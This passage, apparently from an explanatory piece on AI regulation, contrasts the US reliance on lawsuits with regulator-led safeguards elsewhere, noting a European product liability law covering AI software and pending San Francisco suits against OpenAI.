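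The role of lawsuits is the part of the split most particular to the United States. In the other five places, regulators and legislatures produced nearly all the binding safeguards against present harms. That may start to change in Europe, where a new product liability law covers products sold after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. In San Francisco, families suing OpenAI are still waiting for a judge to decide whether AI software is a product.
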